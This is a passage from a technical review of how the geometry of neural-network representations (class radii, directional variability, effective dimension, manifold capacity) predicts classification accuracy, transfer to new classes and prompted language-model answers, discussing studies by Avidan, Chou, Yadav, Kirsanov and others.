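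The sum can greatly overstate the error because it can count the same example once for each wrong class. If a photograph of a dog is closer to the centroids of wolves, foxes and coyotes than to the dog centroid, it is counted three times, although the classifier makes only one mistake. Luthra and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the bound's growth with the number of classes may limit its practical use. The 2026 bound grows in the same way, and its tests used only two classes.

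### Several tasks in one representation

The same images can be classified in many ways, such as by shape into circles and squares or by colour into red and blue. Each task has its own decision axis, the direction from one class centroid to the other. Luthra and colleagues proved that when directional CDNV is small, the decision axes of independent tasks are nearly perpendicular.

Suppose that half the circles and half the squares are red, and let θ be the angle between the shape axis and the colour axis. If the red and blue centroids are a distance d_colour apart, changing the colour moves an average drawing by d_colour × cos θ along the shape axis. Each shape class contains both colours equally, so this movement spreads it out along the very line that separates circles from squares. In at least one of the two shape classes, the resulting variance is (d_colour × cos θ)²/4 or more. It cannot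 exceed the total variance along the shape axis, V × d_shape², which gives

|cos θ| ≤ 2√V × d_shape/d_colour

where V is the larger directional CDNV of the two shape classes. If the distances are equal and V is 0.03, the cosine is at most 0.35, so the axes are at least 70 degrees apart. At V = 0.0025 the minimum angle is about 84 degrees. For a colour task with K equally common classes, the factor 2√V becomes √(2KV), so the limit is weaker when there are more colours.

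Perpendicular axes let one network support many tasks, and they explain how plain CDNV can stay high. For example, suppose a network supports ten independent two-way tasks, each with its own perpendicular axis and with centroids at −1 and +1 on that axis. Noise adds a variance of 0.04 along every axis. For each task, V is 0.04/4 = 0.01, so the error with known centroids is at most 4 percent. But each class also varies along the other nine axes, with a variance of 1 from each of the other tasks, so V_all is 4.7. Most of the spread within each class is information that the other tasks need. If all circles were shrunk to a single point, it would be impossible to tell red circles from blue ones.

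Luthra and colleagues checked the geometry on artificial images in which colour, background, shape and size varied independently. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images without labels and measured the cosines between the decision axes of different tasks. Many axes were substantially aligned in the untrained network, but the median absolute cosine fell close to zero during training.

The proof requires the labels to be independent, but in photographs they often aren't. If most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, animal and background are correlated. Their decision axes can then share a direction without adding much variance within either animal class.

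## Can geometry predict accuracy class by class when many classes compete?

With a hundred classes, the union bound on the error is too loose to be useful. Avidan and colleagues derived a formula that treats all the wrong classes together and predicts a separate accuracy for each class. They tested it on 36 pretrained models of images, sounds and text.

The formula applies to the projection rule, in which a class's score is the dot product of the activation with the class's unit-length centroid. Before computing centroids, Avidan and colleagues standardize each unit's activations to mean zero and variance one over the whole dataset, so the origin is the average of all the data. The radius R of a class is its plain radius divided by its centroid's distance from the origin.

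### What random spread would predict

In their baseline model, the spread of a class has nothing to do with the other classes. Every centroid points in a random direction, and every example lies in a random direction from its centroid. Let N be the number of units and P the number of classes, and choose the unit of length so that a typical centroid has length √N. An example's score for its own class then has a mean of √N and a standard deviation of R. Its score for each wrong class has a mean of zero and a variance of R² + 1, where R² comes from the example's displacement and 1 from chance overlap between centroids. The classifier is right if the true class beats all P − 1 others, so

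accuracy = average over z of [ Φ( (√N + Rz) / √(R² + 1) ) ]^(P − 1)

Here z is a standard normal number, and Φ(x) is the probability that another such number falls below x.

The largest DINOv3 model has N = 4,096 units, so √N is 64, and ImageNet has P = 1,000 classes. The largest of 999 standard normal numbers is typically about 3.2, so the highest-scoring wrong class scores about 3.2R, which reaches 64 only when R is near 20. The formula gives an accuracy of 99.8 percent at R = 10, 83 percent at R = 15 and 48 percent at R = 20. In general, errors become common when R is of the order of √(N/ln P), because the largest of P standard normal numbers grows like √(2 ln P).

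The real classes have radii between 0.4 and 4.3, where the baseline accuracy is nearly 100 percent. Their mean accuracy is 85.5 percent, and accuracy falls steeply with radius within that narrow range. Classes of the same radius also differ in accuracy by far more than the 1 to 3 percentage points that the baseline allows. Among the 89 classes with a radius between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranges from 61.8 to 99.6 percent.

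### Turning each cloud about its centroid

To find out what the baseline lacks, Avidan and colleagues rotated each class's cloud about its centroid, using a different random rotation for each class. This preserves the centroids, the radii and the distances between examples of the same class, and changes only the directions in which the examples lie from their centroid. Accuracy rose from 85.5 percent to 100 percent, and to at least 99.9 percent in eleven other models, including audio and language models.

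After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, a cloud's spread along any given line is about 1.6 percent (1/64) of its radius. Before the rotation, the spread along the worst wrong centroid averaged 12 percent of the radius, about eight times as much. The errors therefore come from spread that lines up with the centroids of particular wrong classes, much more than from the cloud's overall size.

The test locates the errors, but it doesn't show that a better network could avoid them. A mislabelled photograph lies near the centroid of the class it belongs to, so its displacement points toward a class that is counted as wrong. The rotation moves it away from that class, and the classifier then outputs the faulty label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were incorrect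 and that a third of the images had more than one valid label. Those shares may differ in the much larger set of ImageNet images that Avidan and colleagues used.

Another experiment enlarged the clouds by multiplying every displacement by the same large factor. In the baseline, this reduces accuracy to chance, 0.1 percent, but with the real clouds accuracy levelled off at 39.2 percent. A symmetrical cloud could reach at most 50 percent, because for every example that lies outward from its centroid another lies inward. Most classes must therefore spread more along their own centroid than along any other, and direct measurement confirmed this in 930 of the 1,000 classes. Mean accuracy was 87.4 percent in those classes and 60.1 percent in the remaining 70.

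After Avidan and colleagues rotated the clouds, inflating them gave accuracies close to those from the baseline formula. They then rotated each whole cloud about the origin, which also randomizes the directions of the centroids, and this changed almost nothing. They conclude that overlap between centroids plays a minor role, but this last test used clouds that no longer had any special spread towards wrong classes. In the full formula, overlap reduces the true class's initial lead, so it can matter a good deal when the clouds do spread towards wrong classes.

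### The full formula

The formula needs the radius R of the true class and a few measurements of how its cloud lies relative to the centroids:

- σ is the standard deviation of the cloud along a wrong class's centroid, divided by the plain radius. σ_true is the same quantity along the class's own centroid.
- g is the cosine of the angle between the two centroids.
- ρ is the correlation, over the examples of the true class, between displacement along their own centroid and displacement along the wrong one.

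Divide all scores by the length of the true centroid. An example's score for its own class is then 1 + Rσ_true z, where z says how far out the example lies along that centroid, in standard deviations. Its score for a wrong class has a mean of g and a standard deviation of Rσ. Once z is known, the expected wrong score becomes g + Rσρz, and its standard deviation shrinks to Rσ√(1 − ρ²). If the scores are Gaussian, the true class beats this wrong class with probability

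Φ( [1 − g + R(σ_true − ρσ)z] / [Rσ√(1 − ρ²)] )

The predicted accuracy is the product of these probabilities over the wrong classes, averaged over z. Multiplying them assumes that the wrong classes' scores are independent given z.

With a single wrong class, the average over z has a closed form, and the error is

H( (1 − g) / (R√(σ_true² + σ² − 2ρσ_trueσ)) )

where H is the Gaussian tail function. If the two centroids are equally long, this is exactly the Gaussian prediction from the directional CDNV of Luthra and colleagues, H(1/(2√V)). What the theory adds is a way to combine many wrong classes.

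With values close to the DINOv3 averages for a class and its worst competitor (R = 1.5, σ_true = 0.24, σ = 0.12, g = 0.29 and ρ = 0), the error is about 4 percent. Against five such competitors, the formula gives about 9 percent, while adding up the errors would give 19 percent. The formula gives less because it counts an example that loses to several competitors as a single mistake. This tends to happen when the example lies far inward along its own centroid, which gives it a low score for its own class.

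### Why about twenty rivals are enough

For an example with z = −1, the competitor above has a 97 percent probability of staying below the true class. If its σ were 0.03 instead of 0.12, that probability would be practically 100 percent, and including the competitor would barely change the product. Avidan and colleagues therefore keep only the 20 wrong classes with the largest σ, which they call rivals.

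A rival is thus a class whose centroid direction captures much of the true class's spread, even if its centroid is not especially near. In DINOv3, the top rivals of "leopard" are the snow leopard, the jaguar and the cheetah, but the rivals of "king crab" include "plate", and those of "flute" include "stage". The representation of a crab photograph shifts towards "plate" when the crab is served on one. By the standards of Volkov and colleagues, "plate" would be a valid answer for such a picture. In the language model Qwen3-32B, the rivals of "forest" include "park" and "garden", and those of "smile" include "reply" and "nod".

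In DINOv3, each class competes mainly with a few others. When the classifier chooses only among the true class and its top six rivals, its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of its accuracy with all 1,000 classes. For each class, Avidan and colleagues recorded which wrong class scored highest on each of its roughly 1,300 images. On average, a single wrong class scored highest on more than half of the images, and about 14 wrong classes together accounted for 90 percent.

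In language models that predict the next word, the competition is spread over more classes. In the three for which Avidan and colleagues report the figure, it took 32 to 36 of the 319 wrong words to cover 90 percent of examples. Coming within one point of the full accuracy took a median of 54 rivals across all 36 models and 89 across the next-word models. But the formula's error levels off with far fewer rivals; its average size was 6.5 points with 10 rivals, 6.2 with 20 and 6.0 with very many.

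### Heavy tails and the fitted scale

With these measurements alone, the formula overestimates accuracy, predicting a mean of 73.4 percent over the 36 models compared with a measured 67.2 percent. Avidan and colleagues attribute the gap to the Gaussian assumption. The displacements along centroids have heavy tails, so a cloud of a given variance has more extreme examples than a Gaussian would, and these examples cause the errors.

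An exponent ν describes the tail, where the density of displacements of size s falls like 1/s^ν. A smaller ν means a heavier tail. For the largest DINOv3 model, ν is 4.5, so doubling a large threshold makes displacements beyond it only about 11 times rarer. For a Gaussian, doubling the threshold from two to four standard deviations makes them about 700 times rarer.

The remedy is to replace R with λR in the formula, using one λ for all the classes of a model. Avidan and colleagues choose the λ that brings the predicted accuracies closest to the measured ones. For DINOv3, λ is 1.316, which would raise the error against the single competitor in the example from 4 to 9 percent. Across the 36 models, λ correlates with 1/ν at 0.90, which supports the heavy-tail explanation.

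But λ seems to compensate for other errors in the theory as well. Avidan and colleagues refitted it for two variants of the theory. For the next-word models, the mean λ was 1.11 in the main theory, 0.94 in the variant that sets every ρ to zero and 1.36 in the variant that adds correlations between rivals, although the tails were the same in all three. Some of the theory's overestimate of accuracy must also come from the wrong classes beyond the top 20.

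### How well the predictions fit

For DINOv3 on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, predicted and measured accuracies had a correlation of 0.951, with a root-mean-square error of 4.3 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, the task was to identify which of 320 content words, such as "happy" and "forest", came next in short children's stories from the TinyStories collection. The correlation was 0.955, and the error was 6.7 points.

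The table gives averages for the four groups of models. Masked-word models fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it, while next-word models predict a word from only the text before it. Errors are root-mean-square differences per class, in percentage points, and correlations are with the fitted λ.

| Models | Measured accuracy | Predicted, λ = 1 | Error, λ = 1 | Error, fitted λ | Correlation |
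|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vision | 81.2% | 87.6% | 8.0 | 4.7 | 0.951 |
| 3 audio | 61.3% | 65.7% | 8.7 | 7.6 | 0.948 |
| 4 masked-word | 71.5% | 78.5% | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.943 |
| 14 next-word | 52.2% | 58.3% | 9.6 | 7.5 | 0.946 |

Every model had a correlation of at least 0.93. This consistency is the best evidence for the theory, because the models differ in architecture, training method and type of data.

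Fitting λ to the accuracies that the formula is supposed to predict weakens the claim less for the ranking of classes than for a model's mean accuracy. A single number mostly raises or lowers all of a model's predictions together, so the almost correct ranking of a thousand classes must come from the measured geometry. The predicted mean, however, is close to the measured one because of the fit, and without it the prediction is about 6 points too high. Someone could try to estimate λ from the tail exponent instead of the accuracies, but Avidan and colleagues report predictions only with the fitted λ or without λ.

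Radius alone predicts accuracy considerably less well than the formula. Among DINOv3 classes of similar radius, accuracy varied by about 10 points around the mean, more than twice the formula's error.

As with the few-shot SNR, the geometry comes from many labelled examples, at least 1,000 per word and about 1,300 per ImageNet class. Here the measured accuracy comes from the same examples.

### Larger models do not have smaller clouds

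Larger models do not always have more compact classes, even when they are more accurate. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose steadily from 41 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 57 percent at 32 billion, yet the mean radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20. In the DINOv3 family, the radius shrank with size at first, but the largest model had a larger mean radius than the next largest (1.50 against 1.29) and the same accuracy.

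The table compares the smallest and largest model of each family. The values of σ, g and ρ are for each class's top rival, averaged over classes.

| Model | R | σ_true/σ | σ | g | ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.98 | 0.85 | 0.241 | 0.576 | 0.515 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.20 | 1.01 | 0.175 | 0.503 | 0.451 | 56.6% |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.172 | 0.574 | 0.558 | 70.6% |
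| DINOv3 ViT-7B | 1.50 | 2.01 | 0.120 | 0.289 | 0.038 | 85.5% |

In the larger models, less of the spread lies along the top rival's centroid, and the two centroids overlap less. Putting the Qwen3 averages into the formula for a single rival, with λ = 1, gives an error of 17 percent for the smallest model and 11 percent for the largest. (Averages over classes hide a lot of variation, so these figures are only indicative.)

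Avidan and colleagues also count the fall in ρ as an improvement. But in the single-rival formula, lowering ρ with everything else fixed increases the error, because the gap between the two scores is steadier when they rise and fall together. The gains must therefore come from the smaller σ and g, which more than offset the change in ρ.

Qwen3-32B shows a similar pattern across its layers. Prototype accuracy peaks at 56.6 percent three layers before the end and drops to 47.0 percent in the final layer, even though the radius is smallest there. The share of spread along the top rival's centroid rises from 0.175 to 0.224 over the same layers.

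Other evidence also suggests that spread in language models isn't just noise that disappears with scale. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped activations by the exact next token (a word or piece of a word) in 14 models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Differences between contexts of the same next token made up 79 to 91 percent of the total variance in all but one model, with no consistent trend with size. Abrahao also proves that if the right choice between two words in the same category depends on the context, the activations must spread out along the readout directions. A model that uses context to choose between "say" and "said", which share a class in the TinyStories task, therefore can't shrink that class to a point.

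Wu and Papyan's earlier study, *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), seems to show the opposite. They trained small language models on TinyStories and found that normalised within-class variance fell sharply as model size increased. But their version of CDNV divides by an extra squared distance between centroids, so it depends on the overall scale of the activations. Abrahao reports that a CDNV variant of this kind produced a false trend with size in an earlier draft of the same work.

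### Whose accuracy does the formula predict?

The geometric measures here all predict the accuracy of a prototype classifier. To test how well this classifier approximates a trained readout, Avidan and colleagues trained support vector machines on 90 percent of the examples and tested both classifiers on the rest. The trained readout was more accurate by an average of 4.7 points in vision, 6.3 in next-word models, 8.8 in audio and 12.1 in masked-word models. Across classes, the two classifiers' accuracies correlated at 0.87 in vision and 0.76 in next-word models, but only 0.58 in masked-word models, where a good prediction for the prototype classifier therefore gives little information about which words a trained readout will classify poorly.

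The gap between a linear probe and the prototype classifier is small for the largest DINOv3 model. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on this model that reached 88.4 percent on ImageNet's validation images. The prototype classifier reached 85.5 percent, though on a different set of images. The probe scored 90.4 percent on an earlier relabelled version of the validation set, so faulty labels account for some of its remaining errors.

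Geometry is less directly connected to a language model's own next-word predictions than to a prototype classifier's. Avidan and colleagues tested their prototype classifier, which chooses among 320 words, only where one of those words came next. The model itself chooses from its whole vocabulary. They also used activations from the layer where the prototype classifier did best, one to three layers before the last, while the model's output layer uses those from the final layer. Wu and Papyan found that class centroids in their models did not line up with the output layer's weights. The output layer agreed with a nearest-centroid rule far more often than chance, and more often in larger models, but the two classifiers still differed.

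The text itself also limits accuracy. In TinyStories, according to Wu and Papyan, more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three quarters of those. A model that always predicts the comma will be wrong about a quarter of the time, however good its geometry is. Similarly, if a sentence allows either "forest" or "park", an activation between the two centroids may be the right response. This ambiguity is probably one reason masked-word models, which also see the text after the gap, are so much more accurate than next-word models in these tests.

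Ambiguity can also make the geometry worse. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analysed a linear output layer and found that storing a context with k equally likely next words takes about k times as much of the layer's capacity as storing a context with only one. The prediction for "forest" is a single rate averaged over both kinds of context.

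## Do measurements on familiar classes forecast accuracy on new ones?

The few-shot SNR and the formula for many competing classes both need plenty of labelled examples of the classes whose accuracy they predict. A developer choosing a pretrained network often lacks those examples, so Chou and colleagues (2026) measured geometry in image classifiers using only the classes each network had trained on, and tested whether these measurements forecast accuracy on other classes.

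### Similar test accuracy, different transfer

They trained networks from scratch on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using several architectures and two optimisers (algorithms that update a network's weights), SGD and AdamW. For each pairing of architecture and optimiser, they trained up to 48 networks by combining four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks exceeded 99 percent accuracy on the training images and reached 88 to 95 percent on the test images.

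Chou and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to recognise new classes from CIFAR-100 or from ImageNet, whose images they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. They tested whether measurements on CIFAR-10 predicted the probe's test accuracy.

The experiment had 16 settings, each with its own architecture, optimiser and set of new classes. Chou and colleagues computed each measure on CIFAR-10 test images and reported its correlation with probe accuracy in each setting. The table summarises the 16 correlations for each measure.

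| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Sparsity | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Neural collapse | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Confidence | −0.79 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

Numerical rank is the number of directions in which a class varies at least a thousandth as much as it does in its main direction. The sparsity measure is the share of activations that are not zero, so a higher value means less sparsity. The neural-collapse measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between centroids, and a higher value means less collapse.

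Test accuracy on the familiar classes sometimes predicted accuracy on new ones very well, but the sign of the correlation varied. In VGG19 networks trained with SGD, its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was −0.96, so networks with higher test accuracy tended to do worse on the new classes. The correlation was negative in eight of the nine architectures trained with SGD and positive in all five trained with AdamW, so a developer can't use the measure without knowing which sign applies. Effective dimension and utility correlated positively with accuracy on new classes in every setting.

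Higher dimension was associated with better transfer, but larger class clouds in general were not. In 13 of the 16 settings, probe accuracy was higher when the effective radius was smaller. Compression therefore seems to harm transfer by removing directions of variation, rather than by shrinking a class relative to its distance from the others.

The correlations were about as strong when Chou and colleagues measured the geometry on the training images, so the forecast doesn't require held-out data. The correlations don't show that raising a network's dimension would improve its transfer, because the networks in each setting differed mainly in learning rate and weight decay, which could affect both the geometry and the transfer. Chou and colleagues leave interventions on the geometry to future work.

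### Choosing between two releases of a network

A more realistic test used publicly released networks. PyTorch offers 20 architectures with two sets of ImageNet-trained weights each, v1 and v2, and v2 always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted which set would transfer better, but made a prediction only when one set had both higher effective dimension and higher utility, each by more than the combined standard errors. They then trained linear probes on nine other datasets, including ones of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

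Their table lists 14 architectures with a verdict, for a total of 126 comparisons. The geometric rule was right in 92 of them (73 percent), and they report 37 percent for choosing by ImageNet accuracy. The poster for the same study adds a ResNeXt pair with five correct predictions out of nine, which lowers the rule's score to 97 of 135 (72 percent).

The 37 percent figure seems to cover all 20 architectures, since it equals 67 out of 180 comparisons. On the same 126 comparisons as the geometric rule, choosing by ImageNet accuracy is right 40 times, or 32 percent.

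A score this far below half is a weak baseline for the geometric rule, because the opposite choice would do well. Always choosing v1, without measuring anything, would have been right 85 times (67 percent), only seven fewer than the geometric rule. The rule chose v1 in 13 of the 14 pairs, so its entire advantage comes from the remaining pair, a Wide ResNet, where it chose v2 and was right on eight of nine datasets.

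Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, scored between 62 and 76 percent. Always choosing v1 would score about 63 percent over all 20 architectures, so the weakest measures did no better.

The rule gave no verdict on six pairs, and v2 was better in about half of the comparisons within them. This counts in the rule's favour, because neither release had a consistent advantage in most of the pairs without a verdict.

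#### Fewer than 126 independent tests

Eight of the 14 pairs are RegNets, a family of networks with closely related designs, and their results are very similar. On aircraft, v1 was better in all eight pairs, by 12 to 17 percentage points, while on pets v2 was better in seven of the eight, by less than one point. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so the pet classes were probably familiar enough for v2's higher ImageNet accuracy to help. The nine comparisons within each pair also share the same two sets of weights. The 126 comparisons are therefore closer to a handful of independent tests, and treating them all as independent would greatly exaggerate the statistical significance of the evidence.

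#### Where the rule failed

The rule did worst on two large vision transformers, ViT-L and ViT-H. It selected v1 for both, but was right on only four of nine datasets for ViT-L and one of nine for ViT-H. It was right on seven for ViT-B, a smaller transformer.

In the transformer pairs, unlike the others, the v1 weights are a pretrained network with only a linear output layer fitted to ImageNet, while the v2 weights come from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. ViT-L had the largest drop in effective dimension in the table, from 9.56 in v1 to 6.49 in v2. Yet its v2 was 10 points better on aircraft and 8 points better on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species. So lower dimension on the training classes does not always mean worse transfer.

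The size of a difference in dimension poorly predicts the size of the difference in accuracy. The two releases of ResNet-152 had almost the same dimension, 9.48 and 9.14, but v1 was 12 points more accurate on aircraft.

Dimension also cannot rank different architectures by how well they transfer. MobileNet's v1 weights have the highest dimension in the table (13.07), but they transferred worse on all nine datasets than ViT-H's v1 weights, which have a dimension of 9.89.

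The choice of weights also matters less if the developer retrains the whole network. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned every layer on flowers or cars, the two releases reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at the start.

### When only the images change

Dimension forecasts accuracy on new classes, but not on every kind of unfamiliar input. Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images from the same ten classes, corrupted by changes such as noise, fog or pixelation. The networks could use their original output layers, so they needed no probe. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on these images, although it did not work for every corruption and architecture.

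The difference makes sense if the extra dimensions carry information that the original task doesn't need. A probe trained on the new classes can use this information to distinguish them, but an output layer trained on the old classes gains little from it. This would also explain why, in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, very rich training reduced accuracy on new classes but not on corrupted images of the old ones.

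As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the transfer study. A 2025 abstract, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, reports the same link between compressed training classes and poor transfer, but it seems to describe an earlier version of the same work.

### A dimension that needs no labels

Effective dimension and utility require labelled examples of the training classes. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, used the participation ratio of all activations in the last hidden layer, pooled across classes. This measure is simpler and needs only unlabelled inputs.

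Across 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, this label-free dimension was higher in more accurate models. After adjusting for the number of parameters, its correlation with accuracy was 0.67 when measured on ImageNet images and 0.75 when measured on CIFAR-10 images. Yadav describes the CIFAR-10 result as transfer but doesn't mention training a probe on CIFAR-10's classes. Both correlations seem to be with ImageNet accuracy, so they don't show that the dimension forecasts accuracy on new classes.

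The sign was reversed in text models. Yadav fine-tuned eight encoders, including BERT, to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. The correlation between label-free dimension and accuracy was −0.96. The most accurate model had a dimension of 1.27 and the least accurate 4.43.

One simple explanation is the number of classes. Suppose a network maps each of K classes to a single point and places the points at equal distances from one another, as in neural collapse. The activations then vary equally in K − 1 directions, so the participation ratio is K − 1. With two classes the ratio is 1, and a good classifier's ratio should fall toward that value. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is 999, so a good classifier's ratio can keep rising for much longer.

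Two of Yadav's other results fit this account. On a language task with three classes, where the ideal dimension is 2, the best of four models had a dimension of 1.89 and the worst 5.21. In a ResNet18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, keeping only the nine strongest directions of the last hidden layer lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, while discarding one more lowered it by 3 points.

A dimension computed without labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes. Even then, it can't show whether the variance comes from separation between classes or spread within them. Twenty classes collapsed to points that are all the same distance apart have a participation ratio of 19, and so does a single 19-dimensional ball of points with no class structure.

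Yadav argues that the link between dimension and accuracy is causal, because adding noise to the activations changed both. But the noise raised dimension and lowered accuracy, whereas across ImageNet classifiers higher dimension goes with higher accuracy. The loss of accuracy also depended on much more than dimension. At the same noise level, the dimension of a ResNet18 rose by 219 and its accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while the dimension of a DenseNet121 rose by 666 and its accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Noise adds variance in every direction and can obscure the differences between classes, so the change in dimension may be a side effect of the noise rather than the cause of the lower accuracy.

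Yadav also extends the measure to 15 language models that generate text, but reports no accuracy for them. The correlation of 0.69 for these models is between output dimension and the logarithm of output dimension divided by first-layer dimension. Some correlation is expected because output dimension appears in both quantities.

### Is high dimension good or bad?

Lower dimension raises manifold capacity, but higher dimension helps few-shot learning and is associated with better transfer. Untrained networks have very high-dimensional representations, yet they transfer badly. These results are compatible because the analyses measure the dimension of different point clouds and hold different variables fixed.

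| Result | Clouds measured | What stays fixed | Favourable dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold capacity | The classes to separate | Relative radius | Low |
| Few-shot SNR | The new classes | Signal, overlap and number of examples | High |
| Transfer study | The training classes | Architecture and near-perfect training accuracy | High |
| Label-free, ImageNet | All inputs together | Number of parameters, by statistical adjustment | High |
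| Label-free, two-way text task | All inputs together | Number of parameters, by statistical adjustment | Low |

Capacity can fall while few-shot accuracy rises, even when both are measured on the same clouds. For example, if the clouds are balls whose radius is twice the distance of their centroids from the origin, and the centroids lie in unrelated directions, the signal S is 0.5. Doubling the dimension from 10 to 20 then halves the capacity, from about 0.125 to 0.063, but also reduces the five-shot error from about 4 percent to 0.6 percent if there is no signal-noise overlap.

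The few-shot advantage can't explain the transfer study's results, because the probes there had plenty of data, with 500 training images per class in CIFAR-100. With 500 examples and an overlap of 0.01, raising the dimension from 10 to 20 lowers the dimension term in the SNR from 0.0002 to 0.0001, which is negligible compared with the overlap. That term also refers to the new classes, whereas Chou and colleagues measured the training classes.

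Chou and colleagues instead suggest overspecialisation as the explanation. To tell cats from trucks, a network doesn't need to record whether an animal's coat has stripes. If training removes that variation, the network's activations for cats vary along one fewer direction, with no loss of accuracy on cats. A probe that must later tell tigers from lions, two of the classes in CIFAR-100, then lacks a useful feature. This explanation fits the correlations, but they present it as a hypothesis that still needs a theoretical basis.

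High dimension can predict better accuracy on new classes when it is measured in the training classes, but worse accuracy when it is measured in the new classes themselves. In the ResNet-18 networks of *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, the probe had to separate the clouds of the new classes, and the growth in those clouds' dimension lowered capacity. The claim that "dimension predicts transfer" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which classes' dimension is meant.

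Chou and colleagues restrict their claim to networks that have learned the training classes about equally well. Without this restriction, the other quantities may vary too. An untrained network's clouds may extend in many directions, but this helps few-shot learning little if their centroids are close together relative to their spread. With five examples and no overlap, a dimension of 400 and a signal of 0.02 give an error of about 33 percent, while a dimension of 40 and a signal of 0.5 give an error of 0.02 percent.

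Training thus tends to remove directions that don't help and then, if it goes too far, some that other tasks need. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) finds a related trade-off in a mathematical model of pretraining followed by linear probing. In that paper, size means the number of directions the representation keeps, not the participation ratio of a class. Under a broad range of conditions, keeping a well-chosen number of directions gives a lower error than keeping all of them, even though the error formula includes a penalty for missing signal.

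## Does geometry predict how accurately a prompted language model answers?

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le et al., 2020) was the first study to measure manifold capacity in transformers. It covered BERT and three related models, which predict masked words, and the first GPT, which predicts the next word. Each class was a set of 50 word occurrences, grouped for example by word (80 frequent words) or by part of speech (33 classes).

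When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, the capacity for words, parts of speech and named entities rose through the layers, as it does in image classifiers, while radius, dimension and the correlations between centroids fell. When the word was visible, its capacity was highest at the input and fell as later layers mixed in information from the surrounding text.

Capacity and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. For the visible words, the capacity for parts of speech fell with depth, yet linear classifiers trained on 80 percent of the examples became more accurate. Mamou and colleagues explain that the clouds became more entangled overall, while different uses of the same word, such as "run" as a noun and as a verb, moved apart. A classifier needs plenty of training data to exploit this separation. Classifiers trained on only 10 percent of the examples became less accurate with depth.

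### The model brings its own readout

These measurements concern what a trained readout could extract, not what the model would answer. A next-word model can classify a text if the prompt ends with a word such as "Category:" and the model continues with a label. Its output layer then acts as the readout. This layer has a weight vector w for every token in the vocabulary and gives each token the score w·h, where h is the final activation at the last position of the prompt. The choice between labels A and B depends on the sign of

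(w_A − w_B)·h

This is a linear readout, but its weights come from pretraining and not from examples of the task. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, show how this limits accuracy. For any direction u, let S(u) be the share of activations on the correct side of the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to u, and let S* be its largest value over all directions. Whenever the model answers correctly, the right label has outscored the wrong one, so the activation is on the correct side of the hyperplane perpendicular to w_A − w_B. Therefore

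accuracy ≤ S(w_A − w_B) ≤ S*

Accuracy reaches S* if w_A − w_B points in the best direction (readout alignment) and no third token outscores both labels.

A model can answer inaccurately even when its representation separates two classes almost perfectly, if w_A − w_B is poorly aligned with the line joining the class centroids. Suppose two Gaussian clouds have standard deviation σ in every direction, their centroids are 6σ apart, and the decision boundary passes midway between them. The error is 0.13 percent if w_A − w_B points along the line joining the centroids, 7 percent if it is 60 degrees from that line, and 30 percent if it is 80 degrees from it. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically within a degree of perpendicular to the line, which gives an error of about 48 percent.

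### One set of sentences, several prompts

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, used capacity to distinguish poor representations from poor readout alignment. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences that each combined one of five sentiments (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise) with one of five topics and one of five intents, such as literal or sarcastic. For example, a fan's mock praise for a team that keeps fumbling the ball counts as anger, sports and sarcasm. The final dataset had 500 sentences for building prompts and 500 for testing, and each half had 100 sentences per category.

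The main model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 units each and no extra training to follow instructions. An instruction prompt described the task, listed the categories, and ended with the test sentence and "Category:". A demonstration prompt instead gave between 1 and 40 labelled sentences before the test sentence. A control prompt contained only the test sentence and "Category:".

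Kirsanov and colleagues measured capacity on two kinds of activations. Sentence-level activations, averaged over the tokens of the test sentence, show how the model represents the sentence before preparing an answer. Last-token activations come from the end of the prompt, and those in the final layer determine the answer. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was the first token of the right label.

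### Higher capacity with lower accuracy

On the sentiment task, the instruction gave higher accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations. Larger sets of demonstrations were more accurate than the instruction, but accuracy soon levelled off. Last-token capacity was higher with even a couple of demonstrations than with the instruction, so choosing between these two prompts by capacity would have meant picking the less accurate one.

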